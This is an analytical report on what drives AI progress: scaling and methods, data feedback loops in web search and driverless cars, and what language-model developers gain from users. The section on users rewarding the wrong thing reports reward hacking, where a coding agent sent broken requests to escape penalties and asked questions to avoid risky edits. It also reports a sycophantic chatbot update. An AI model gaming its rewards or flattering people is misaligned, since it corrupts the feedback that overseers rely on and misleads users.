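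Part of that speed-up may come from the tests. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks appeared around the same time, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. These benchmarks also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's early suite had a similar division. About a quarter of its tasks were very short single actions, and the longer tasks probably separate models more sharply because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. Steady improvement could then look like acceleration as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

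Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found a related distortion. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. The distortion could have exaggerated the growth in horizons while models were passing through that range, but it can't account for the growth from two hours to a week.

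There is no clear second change of slope in 2026. After METR's January update, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the time horizon was growing tenfold a year. Faisal reports the same rate for November, and it falls within the interval around Metavert's slightly slower figure. On the ECI, Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for earlier reasoning models, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is just one data point.

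Individual companies have changed pace, however. nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 break almost entirely to OpenAI, whose models then led the field for a while. The slope of Anthropic's trend doubled only in late 2025, which fits METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before (cited in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the benefit of reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. On that reading, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's speedup was not a second acceleration of the frontier.

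### Compute against better methods

The most detailed attempt to divide up the credit for progress is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam benchmark. They then fitted this equation:

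ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of the score y, corrected for guessing. The compute, c, is again calculated from the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The term δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures improvements in methods that spread to all developers. The term ν depends only on the developer, and ε is the remainder specific to each model.

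The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%. Dividing any other term by β gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. Models from the last period had log-odds 0.69 higher than equally large models from the first, so matching a late-2024 model with the methods of early 2023 would have taken about 7.5 times the compute (10 to the power 0.69/0.79).

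Mertens and colleagues used the equation to explain two changes. The best score in their data rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. Over time, the smallest model from a main developer that could score at least 15% also became smaller.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
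|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Differences between the two developers | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Features of the individual models | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the entire rise in performance at the frontier. By another calculation, it explains 77% of the performance of the best early model and 88% of that of the best late one, which Mertens and colleagues summarise as 80% to 90%. Across all 809 models, rather than just the best, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer about 14%, and features of individual models 47%.

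Developer skill matters much more for smaller models. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as the small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even within one company, efficiency differed 41-fold between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among the main developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included.

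These findings rest mainly on one benchmark, although repeating the analysis with a mathematics test, MATH Level 5, gave similar results, with an 11-fold gain from shared methods. The data stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. When ten reasoning models were included, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but still contributed most. The parameter and token counts for several large proprietary models are outside estimates, but dropping these models didn't change the overall pattern.

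The 5,000-fold figure needs more caution than the others because Llama 2 was only the best early model in the dataset. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in early 2023. The compute used for notable models grows about fourfold a year, or about ninefold over the roughly 19 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods. The 7.5-fold gain from shared methods is therefore nearly as important as compute.

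The estimates also depend on which models are included. Among the 61 larger models from the main developers, β is only 0.47 and the period effect is 0.80. By the same conversion, shared methods were equivalent to about a 50-fold increase in compute, although this figure is very uncertain with so few models. Compute was probably still the largest driver at the frontier, but its lead over better methods is less certain than the headline share suggests.

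The volume of training text is already part of c, so the equation can't separate a larger model from one trained on more text. Any benefit from better or exclusive data, including data from users, would mostly be counted under the developer or the individual model. Differences between developers added just 0.3 to the frontier gain of 2.5, which is modest evidence against user data as a main driver up to early 2025. The evidence is only modest because the 0.3 compares OpenAI with Meta alone, and the standard error of the OpenAI estimate is almost as large as the estimate.

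### Methods that pay off only at scale

Compute and methods may not be separate causes. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they cut it by a factor of 7.9, well short of the 21.7 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

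Comparing designs at different sizes revealed much of the missing gain. After 2017, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. To reach a fairly low level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Extending both trends to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gap. Balancing model size and the amount of training text better, as the Chinchilla experiments showed how to do, adds another 3.7-fold gain.

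Measured on a logarithmic scale, those two innovations account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Both give larger gains to developers with more compute. So as compute budgets grew exponentially, measured algorithmic progress could grow with them even without new inventions.

The measured rate of efficiency growth depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with one further improvement, mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models appears to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but the growth rate is zero relative to an ordinary transformer because they are always twice as efficient.

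The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model. The 352-fold figure is also sensitive to small errors in the slope of the LSTM's curve, and the experiments leave out reasoning models and better training data. Still, the direction of the result suggests that a published algorithm may be worth much less to a follower that can't afford to run it at full size.

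The enormous efficiency gains that Mertens and colleagues found in small models don't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues tested the architecture and training procedure of very small models by how well the models predict text. The differences that Mertens and colleagues found also include the effects of better datasets, specialised training and learning from a stronger model's outputs, all of which can raise a small model's benchmark score. A follower short of compute has more to gain from these methods than from the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested.

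### More chips, more users, better models

If compute drives progress at the frontier, its supply should matter a great deal, and that supply is growing more slowly than before. Bogaart and colleagues report Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the change isn't statistically significant and may be a lull between generations of chips.

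Chip growth thus slowed at about the time that both records of capability began to rise faster. Compute can still be the main driver, since developers take time to install chips and can devote a larger share of them to training. But better methods must also have helped. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models cost much more to run. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used so much of the available compute that its share could no longer keep growing quickly. The November results show no such slowdown yet.

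Deployment has grown quickly over the same years. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures don't show whether wider use is making the models better.

The parallel growth of deployment and capability is weak evidence that deployment improves the models. Any two quantities that grow steadily will be almost perfectly correlated over time, whether or not one affects the other. Better models attract users, so capability could be driving deployment. Investment could also be driving both, since it pays for the chips used to train models and serve customers. And if deployment does improve the models, it may do so through revenue rather than user data.

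The timing of progress is weak evidence against the idea that a feedback loop from users drove it. METR's time horizon was already growing exponentially between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release brought chatbots a mass audience, and in the original data the trend continued smoothly through the release. The abrupt change came about two years later, with a new way of training, whereas a loop fed by users should have built up gradually as their numbers grew. A better test would compare developers with many users to those with few, or find cases where deployment changed for reasons unrelated to model quality.

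## Did more users and more data lock in the leaders in web search and driverless cars?

Web search and driverless cars allow closer tests of the data feedback loop than the overall growth of AI does. Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches, so if user data locks in a leader anywhere, search is a likely place. Researchers have varied the amount of data available to a search engine without changing its program, and have paid people to switch from Google to its main rival. In driving, a company whose customers have covered billions of miles competes with one that runs a much smaller fleet of taxis.

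### When the loop compounds

A customer's data may improve a product for everyone or only for that customer. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, call these across-user and within-user learning. A search engine that records which link most people click after a query can show that link first to everybody, whereas a music service that adapts to one listener's taste improves only for that listener. Within-user learning discourages existing customers from leaving, because a new provider has no data on them. Across-user learning is a bigger obstacle for a follower, since it gives the leader a better product even for people who have never used either product.

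In Hagiu and Wright's model, the leader's advantage depends on how much each firm's product improves with additional data, how much data each firm has collected, and which firm customers expect to win, since they may join that firm and supply the data that improve its product. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, Hagiu and Wright tell executives and investors that people usually "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers".

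Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, are more pessimistic about followers. In their model, two firms repeatedly decide how much to invest in quality, and data about users make quality cheaper to produce. Such markets move towards monopoly under very mild conditions. If the smaller firm has better technology and spends heavily on a better product, the leader can copy the product at lower cost and regain its lead. Investors foresee this and don't fund the smaller firm, and the leader, facing no threat, has little reason to innovate either. An early version of the paper named search engines, maps and self-driving cars as markets of this kind.

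Farboodi and Veldkamp (2022), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, find increasing returns at first, because data help a firm grow and a larger firm generates more data. In the long run returns diminish, because firms in the model use data to make forecasts, and no forecast can be better than perfect. Data that helped a firm invent new products might not have the same limit.

A simple calculation shows what has to be large for the loop to run away. Suppose a firm gains 1,000 users, and their data improve the product enough to attract 1,000g more, whose data attract another 1,000g², and so on. If g is below 1, the firm ends up with

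1,000 × (1 + g + g² + …) = 1,000/(1 − g)

additional users. That is 1,010 if g is 0.01 and 2,000 if g is 0.5. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the firm keeps gaining until it has the whole market. The calculation leaves out the investment decisions that drive Prüfer and Schottmüller's result.

For g to be large, extra data must still noticeably improve the product at the leader's size, and customers must switch because of the improvement. This requires the firms to compete for the same users. Improvements to Google win few users from Chinese search engines, for example, because the Chinese government blocks Google. The follower must also be unable to buy equivalent data or pay staff to produce it. Because returns to data usually diminish, g tends to fall as a firm grows, and the loop levels off.

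### What extra data do for search results

Search engines record which links people click after each query and use the records to rank links for later users. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, measured the value of these records with the help of Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020 they drew 5,000 queries, from very common ones to those that came up about once a week. Cliqz answered each query 12 times, using a different share of its click records each time, from 0.1% to 100%, while its program and its index of web pages stayed the same. Assessors who didn't know where the results came from then rated a selection of them, covering 493 queries, on a seven-point scale.

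For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and by then they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, Cliqz's results were much worse than for popular ones and were still improving when it used all of its data, while Google's were only slightly worse. Rare queries made up 74% of the searches, so they explain most of the difference in overall quality between Cliqz and Google.

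Part of the effect on rare queries may come from rounding. To simulate having less data, the experiment multiplied the number of clicks on each link by the chosen percentage and rounded down. A link with ten clicks kept five of them at the 50% setting, but a link with one click lost it at every setting below 100%. A real search engine with half as many users would still have recorded about half of those single clicks. Klein and colleagues believe their results understate the value of data, because Cliqz didn't retrain its program on the smaller records and because cutting every count in proportion adds no random noise, but the rounding tends to overstate it.

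Whether a query is rare also depends on the size of the search engine. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, found that about 39% of searches on Microsoft's Bing were for queries that came up fewer than 100 times a year, or about twice a week. The comparison with Cliqz's 74% is rough, but a larger search engine clearly has a smaller share of searches for which it has almost no data.

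Allcott and colleagues also estimated how fast Bing learns. They followed 43,991 queries that Bing had not recorded in the previous year and measured how often people clicked the top result. That rate can change for reasons unrelated to learning. For example, someone who looks up a news story late may already know it and not need to click. So they used only the changes in clicks that they could predict from changes in the top result. The click rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of earlier searches, so each doubling of the data added about the same amount. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work speculative because it rests on strong assumptions and applies results for new queries to popular ones.

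Schäfer and Sapi found similar diminishing returns in Yahoo's search records (*Complementarities in learning from data*). The click rate rose by 3 to 5 percentage points between a query's first search and its 5,000th, while the Bing estimate predicts a gain of 6.1 points over the same range. Yahoo also learned faster from searches when it had personal information about the users, such as their browsing history. A leader that knows its users well may therefore learn more from each search than a follower that sees only anonymous queries.

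A follower can sometimes use the leader's data. Klein and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Lei, Chen and Sen at a smaller Chinese search engine that used the market leader's suggestions to improve those it showed people typing a query. When the researchers cut off this source for some users, the click rate on suggestions fell by 4.6%. Cliqz instead used browser software to collect users' queries and clicks on every search engine, including Google, and removed the users' identities.

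### Why people stay with Google

A small improvement in search results could still matter if many people switched because of it. Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 people who searched the web on desktop computers, 96% of whom mainly used Google. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a control group or one of three treatments, and a browser extension recorded their searches.

| Treatment for Google users | Result |
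|---|---|
| Choose a default search engine, with no payment | 1.2% chose Bing |
| $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then a free choice | 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| $10 to make Bing the default for two days, with no reminder afterwards | 81% accepted, and Bing's share among those was 46% after two months |

Most people preferred Google when asked, but many changed their minds after using Bing. Of those who chose to keep Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected. Among people who stayed with Bing after the two-day payment, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered.

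The researchers also made Bing worse for some of the people who had switched for $10, using the extension to reverse the order of its ordinary results on every page. These people rated Bing's quality lower, yet its market share fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points. The standard error was 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 9 points.

From these responses, Allcott and colleagues built a model of the American desktop market. If everyone paid attention, knew the quality of both search engines and could switch without effort, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. If Google had to share its click data, however, its own share would stay at 88.9%. Even with attentive and well-informed users, data sharing would cost Google less than half a percentage point. In the model, feedback through data enlarges the effect of other changes on market share by only about 1%, which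 corresponds to a g of about 0.01. The effects of data remain minor even with the strongest response to quality that the experiment allows. (Microsoft supplied the Bing records, three of the five researchers have worked at Microsoft Research, and one has done litigation consulting for Google.)

Klein and colleagues nevertheless conclude that data sharing is necessary for competition in search, though probably not sufficient. The two studies are compatible because Cliqz was tiny and Bing is the second-largest search engine. A newcomer may need far more data on rare queries before people will tolerate its results, and Bing passed that point long ago. If so, the need for data makes it hard to enter the market, but additional data do little to widen the leader's margin over its closest rival. Cliqz announced its closure shortly after the experiment. Hagiu and Wright warn in *Data-enabled learning*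 that forcing leaders to share data can have side effects that leave customers worse off.

Google began as a follower. Yahoo led the market in the 1990s, when its staff sorted websites into categories by hand. Google's original method ranked pages by the links between them and needed no data from users. According to Klein and colleagues, Google started using click records in 2001 and led the market by 2003. Its better ranking method let it overtake a rival with more users, though that rival wasn't yet learning much from them.

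No rival has repeated this. Microsoft built a version of ChatGPT into Bing in February 2023, and by September 2024 market shares had hardly moved. Klein and colleagues take this as a sign that even a large investment in a better program can't make up for Google's data. The experiment with Bing suggests another explanation, that most Google users never tried the new version.

### More products or longer histories at Amazon

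In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari and colleagues (2019) studied Amazon's weekly sales forecasts for each product. The forecasts improved as a product's sales history got longer, with diminishing returns, as Klein and colleagues also note. Adding more products to a category made almost no difference, with a few exceptions.

Amazon therefore gained little accuracy from the breadth of its catalogue, the part of its data that grows fastest when the business expands. Long histories do give it a head start, since a rival can't produce ten years of sales in one year, but that advantage shrinks over time. A common statistical rule is that the avoidable part of a forecasting error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Under that rule, a rival with one year of history would have 3.2 times the avoidable error of a leader with ten. The ratio would fall to 1.8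 after three more years and to about 1.3 after ten, even though the leader would also keep collecting data.

### Miles on the road and driverless cars

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, appears to lead Tesla in driverless cars despite having far fewer miles. By the end of 2025, Tesla's customers had driven several billion miles with its driver-assistance software, by Tesla's own count, but they had to be ready to take over. Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. They were giving more than half a million rides a week that November, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), although Waymo had paused driverless rides on freeways.

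Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Tesla launched its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and removed the employee from some cars in January 2026. Tesla therefore reached driverless service about five years after Waymo, despite having many times more driving miles. *Self-Driving Taxis Scale Up*, written as Tesla prepared its launch, judged Tesla "notably behind Waymo" at running a taxi service. The article also noted that Tesla builds its own cars in large numbers and at much lower cost, so it might expand quickly once its software worked well enough.

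Waymo's research shows that more data improves driving models. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians would move over the next 11 seconds, given the previous five. The models' loss fell towards a floor as a power law in training compute, as it does for language models. With ten times the compute, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

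Better predictions also led to better driving in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues adapted the models to steer a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car caused a collision or travelled significantly more or less distance than a human driver had. Models with more training compute failed less often, but compute varied by only a little over two orders of magnitude, too narrow a range to establish how failures would fall at larger scales. The floor in the loss could be the true limit of predictability or a result of the small dataset and simplified scene descriptions.

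For the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. That seems to favour whoever has the most cars on the road, but a follower with enough money can also hire drivers to collect data. The study used only 5.6 million miles, about 2% of Waymo's driverless total, and Waymo's own safety drivers drove all of them.

A driving company can also learn from other people's driving. Baniodeh and colleagues trained some models only on the road users around Waymo's cars, and these models could still predict the Waymo car itself. Ten observed miles were as useful for training as two to three miles demonstrated by Waymo's drivers. Waymo's sensors recorded all of this traffic, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

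Tesla's fleet should be most valuable for rare events, just as Google's size helps most with rare queries. A situation that occurs once in 10 million miles would probably not appear in the 5.6 million miles of the Waymo study. It would appear about 27 times in 270 million miles and 500 times in 5 billion. Baniodeh and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which adding more unusual situations to the training data improved performance significantly. But to benefit, Tesla has to recognise these situations, upload the data and work out what the car should have done. Its human drivers also take over in some situations that a driverless car would have to handle alone, so the records don't always show what the software would have done.

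The feedback loop from better software to more data may be weak in driving. Tesla collects data from the cars it sells, and people may buy them for the price, range or design as well as the software. A better driving model brings in more data only to the extent that it increases car sales. Taxi services compete for the same passengers only in cities where more than one operates.

Comparing Waymo and Tesla can't isolate the effect of data, because the companies differ in so much else. Waymo combines cameras with radar and laser sensors, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such a combination indispensable. Tesla relies mainly on cameras, which keep its cars cheap. Waymo also chooses which cities to enter and maps an area in detail before offering rides there, whereas Tesla's software has to work wherever its customers drive. Tesla's task is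 harder, so Waymo's earlier driverless service in selected cities doesn't prove that it has the better driving model. Waymo also started earlier, as a Google project in 2009, and its parent company could fund it for years before it had paying passengers. Tesla's enormous fleet wasn't enough to make it first, but it might have been further behind with a smaller one.

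## What do developers of language models gain from having more users?

Search engines and driverless cars collect records that a program can learn from almost directly, such as the link a person clicked or the path a driver took. A chatbot conversation is harder to learn from. The user's question may be new, but the model wrote the answer, and the record often doesn't show whether the answer was good.

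### From a conversation to a better model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula, complains that the answer is wrong, and then gets one that works. The developer can learn from this only if it receives the conversation under terms that allow training. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from business customers, including requests that other companies' apps send to its models through a programming interface (API). If another company runs an open-weight model, the model's developer doesn't receive the conversation.

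These exclusions cover a lot of text. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for its customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Eight days at that rate equals the world's estimated stock of public human text. Much of this traffic is repeated context and text that models wrote, so it is far less useful for training than human writing, but developers clearly have plenty of conversations.

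Individuals generally have to act to keep their conversations out of training. The table lists the rules for individuals, taken from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025).

| Developer | What it may train on | What the user can do |
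|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT conversations and tasks given to Codex, its coding agent | Opt out or use temporary chats, though rating an answer can still release the whole conversation |
| Anthropic | Claude chats and coding sessions, which it keeps for up to five years | Switch training off, which cuts storage to 30 days |
| Google | Gemini chats and the files people share in them | Turn off "Keep Activity" or use temporary chats, though feedback can release the last 24 hours of chats |
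| Meta | Conversations with Meta AI, and adults' public posts | In the European Union, object through a form |

Two of these policies were new in 2025. Meta had delayed training on Europeans' public posts while regulators clarified the law, although it was already training on users' data elsewhere. Anthropic had trained only on the chats of people who opted in, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

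The developer then filters the data it has collected. OpenAI removes personal information, and Meta also removes duplicates and low-quality content. In the spreadsheet example, the filter might delete the names and figures that explain what the formula was for. Thousands of other people have probably asked nearly the same question, so the conversation may add little even if the filter removes nothing from it.

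Most of the value is probably lost at the next step, labelling. The user's complaint suggests that the first answer was wrong, but closing the window after the second could mean either that it worked or that the user gave up. A thumbs-up carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show which part of a long answer was right. To learn more, Google has people read a subset of chats, judge the answers and suggest better ones. The user then supplies the question and a paid reviewer supplies the answer, but a follower without users can pay people to write both.

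Leading developers pay for such work too. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company asked experienced professionals to create examples of office work and used earlier models to generate more data. DeepSeek (2026) reports that its research team produced the question-and-answer pairs for its V4 model, with only "a small portion potentially based on user input".

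Developers finally use what remains of the conversation in training. They first train a model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which user ratings may be one of several reward signals. European Union law requires developers to summarise their training data, and OpenAI's summary, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) and Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) all list user data. None of the four companies says how much user data it uses or how those data affect the model. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* graded these summaries between C+ and D+ for transparency and usefulness.

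### What Cursor measured

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, has published some of the few measurements of what a model gains from its users. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion, so the company learns at once whether the programmer wanted it.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turned these reactions into rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

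0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain in acceptance rate therefore came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. That makes the editor less distracting, but it is weak evidence that the model got better at writing code.

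Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* reports a test in which different users received different versions. With the newly trained version, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. It gives no error ranges. These gains are useful for a product but small for a developer trying to overtake a rival, although Cursor could repeat the process many times.

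Both systems learn mainly from reactions to the current version of the model. After training changes the model, reactions to the old version are less useful, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect new ones. A steady supply of new conversations therefore matters more for this method than a stockpile of old ones, and a follower can have that supply as soon as it has enough users.

It is unclear how many users are enough. Cursor's Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and each round of training for its Composer model uses billions of tokens. Testing a change takes far less data. If users keep half of all edits, a standard rule of thumb suggests that detecting a 2.28% relative rise in that share takes about 31,000 edits in each test group.

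Cursor had a very rich supply of user feedback, but it also depended on an open-source model and a great deal of synthetic training data. It built Composer on the open-source model to get a useful product to programmers quickly, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, mainly to train the model on harder problems.

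### When users reward the wrong thing

Cursor's models also exploited flaws in the feedback. Composer learned to send deliberately broken requests to other programs on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded examples with broken requests and so never penalised them. It also began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

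OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

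Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the updated model's behaviour was slightly off. But a small group of users liked the update in a trial, and OpenAI released it.

A larger trial of the same kind would have had the same flaw. Suppose each rating equals the true quality of an answer, plus a bias b in favour of flattery, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The average of n ratings then has an error of b, give or take about σ/√n. More ratings reduce the noise but not the bias. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should be a better guide but takes longer to measure.

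Wide use did help OpenAI find the fault. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday from early use and feedback, and began withdrawing the update on Monday. A developer benefits from having users in this way even if it never trains on their conversations.

### Paying for compute

Users also bring in money, which developers can spend on chips. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic took in about $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion of it on compute to serve customers. The remaining $1.8 billion would have covered only 44% of the $4.1 billion it spent on compute for research and training, even before it paid its staff, so investors had to make up the difference.

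OpenAI was in a similar position. Epoch AI estimates that from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model, OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion running its models. Its spending on research compute was on track to reach about $9 billion that year, up from $5 billion in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Customers therefore paid for part of the leaders' research in 2025, and much of the rest depended on investors' expectations of future customers.

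That may have changed in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $65 billion in August. If serving customers still took 60% of revenue, as it did in 2025, about $26 billion a year would be left for research and other costs. That share could be quite different by now, but revenue on this scale could support far more research than Anthropic's revenue could a year earlier.

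Serving those users leaves fewer chips for researchers in the short run, because developers can't always get more quickly. In 2025, it took about 40% of Anthropic's spending on compute. In the longer run, customers who pay more than they cost to serve let a developer buy more chips, whereas free users take up computing time without paying a subscription. Competition for customers can also shorten training. Epoch AI thinks market pressure is one reason OpenAI released GPT-5 without spending more time and compute on the later stages of its training.

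The evidence that revenue from users helps developers improve their models and attract more users is still stronger than the evidence that user data does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Anthropic's computing power probably grew even faster than OpenAI's. Google and Meta can also pay for chips with advertising revenue from their older products, so they don't need a popular chatbot to fund them.

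### Users and capability in late 2026

If user data determined which developer had the best model, the companies with the most users should lead. Models released in late 2026 learned from earlier conversations, so user numbers from 2025 are a fair comparison. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users. That autumn, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. Anthropic's Claude had far fewer users.

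In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's best models were close to these two, and Meta's were further behind. Yet Anthropic had the fewest users of the four companies, and Meta was one of the two with the most. OpenAI had both many users and a strong model.

Four companies are too few for a firm conclusion. Suppose the order by users is OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic (OpenAI is first because its figure is weekly), and the order by capability is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the orders matched and −1 if they were opposite, is −0.4. Two random orders would match this badly or worse three times in eight. The comparison shows that having the most users isn't enough to lead, but it doesn't rule out that user data help. The capability index mostly tests technical and academic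 skills, so it would largely miss the understanding of dialects, local knowledge and humour that Meta says its models will gain from Europeans' data.

Until it changed its terms in 2025, Anthropic trained by default on almost none of its users' chats, yet it had already become a leading developer. Its progress sped up in late 2025, soon after the new terms took effect. User data could have contributed, but the first models to show the speed-up came out so soon afterwards that there was little time to collect and use much of it. The switch to reasoning training, which nostalgebraist suspects was the cause, is a more likely explanation.

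DeepSeek doesn't fit the user-data theory well either, because its technical progress came before its large audience. Its V3 model was already close behind American models at the end of 2024, when few people used its chatbot. The chatbot became popular worldwide only in January 2025, after DeepSeek had released its reasoning model, R1. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that is surely an exaggeration.

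Meta had one of the world's largest collections of user data but needed something else to catch up. Billions of people used Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and outside Europe the company was already training on their public posts and their conversations with its AI. Yet its Llama 4 models disappointed many software developers in April 2025, and Meta delayed the largest of them. In June it agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which pays people to write and label training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead its AI work. Meta wanted Scale's people as well as its data, so the price doesn't show how much commissioned data are worth.

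### Could data from long tasks matter more?

Most of this evidence concerns chat, and the data loop may be stronger now that people give models much longer jobs. An agent that spends three hours changing a program leaves a record of every step, and the result is easier to judge, by whether the program passes its tests and whether the customer keeps the work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect such feedback to be rarer but clearer than reactions to single edits. Users would also supply realistic tasks, which developers lack in many fields outside mathematics and programming.

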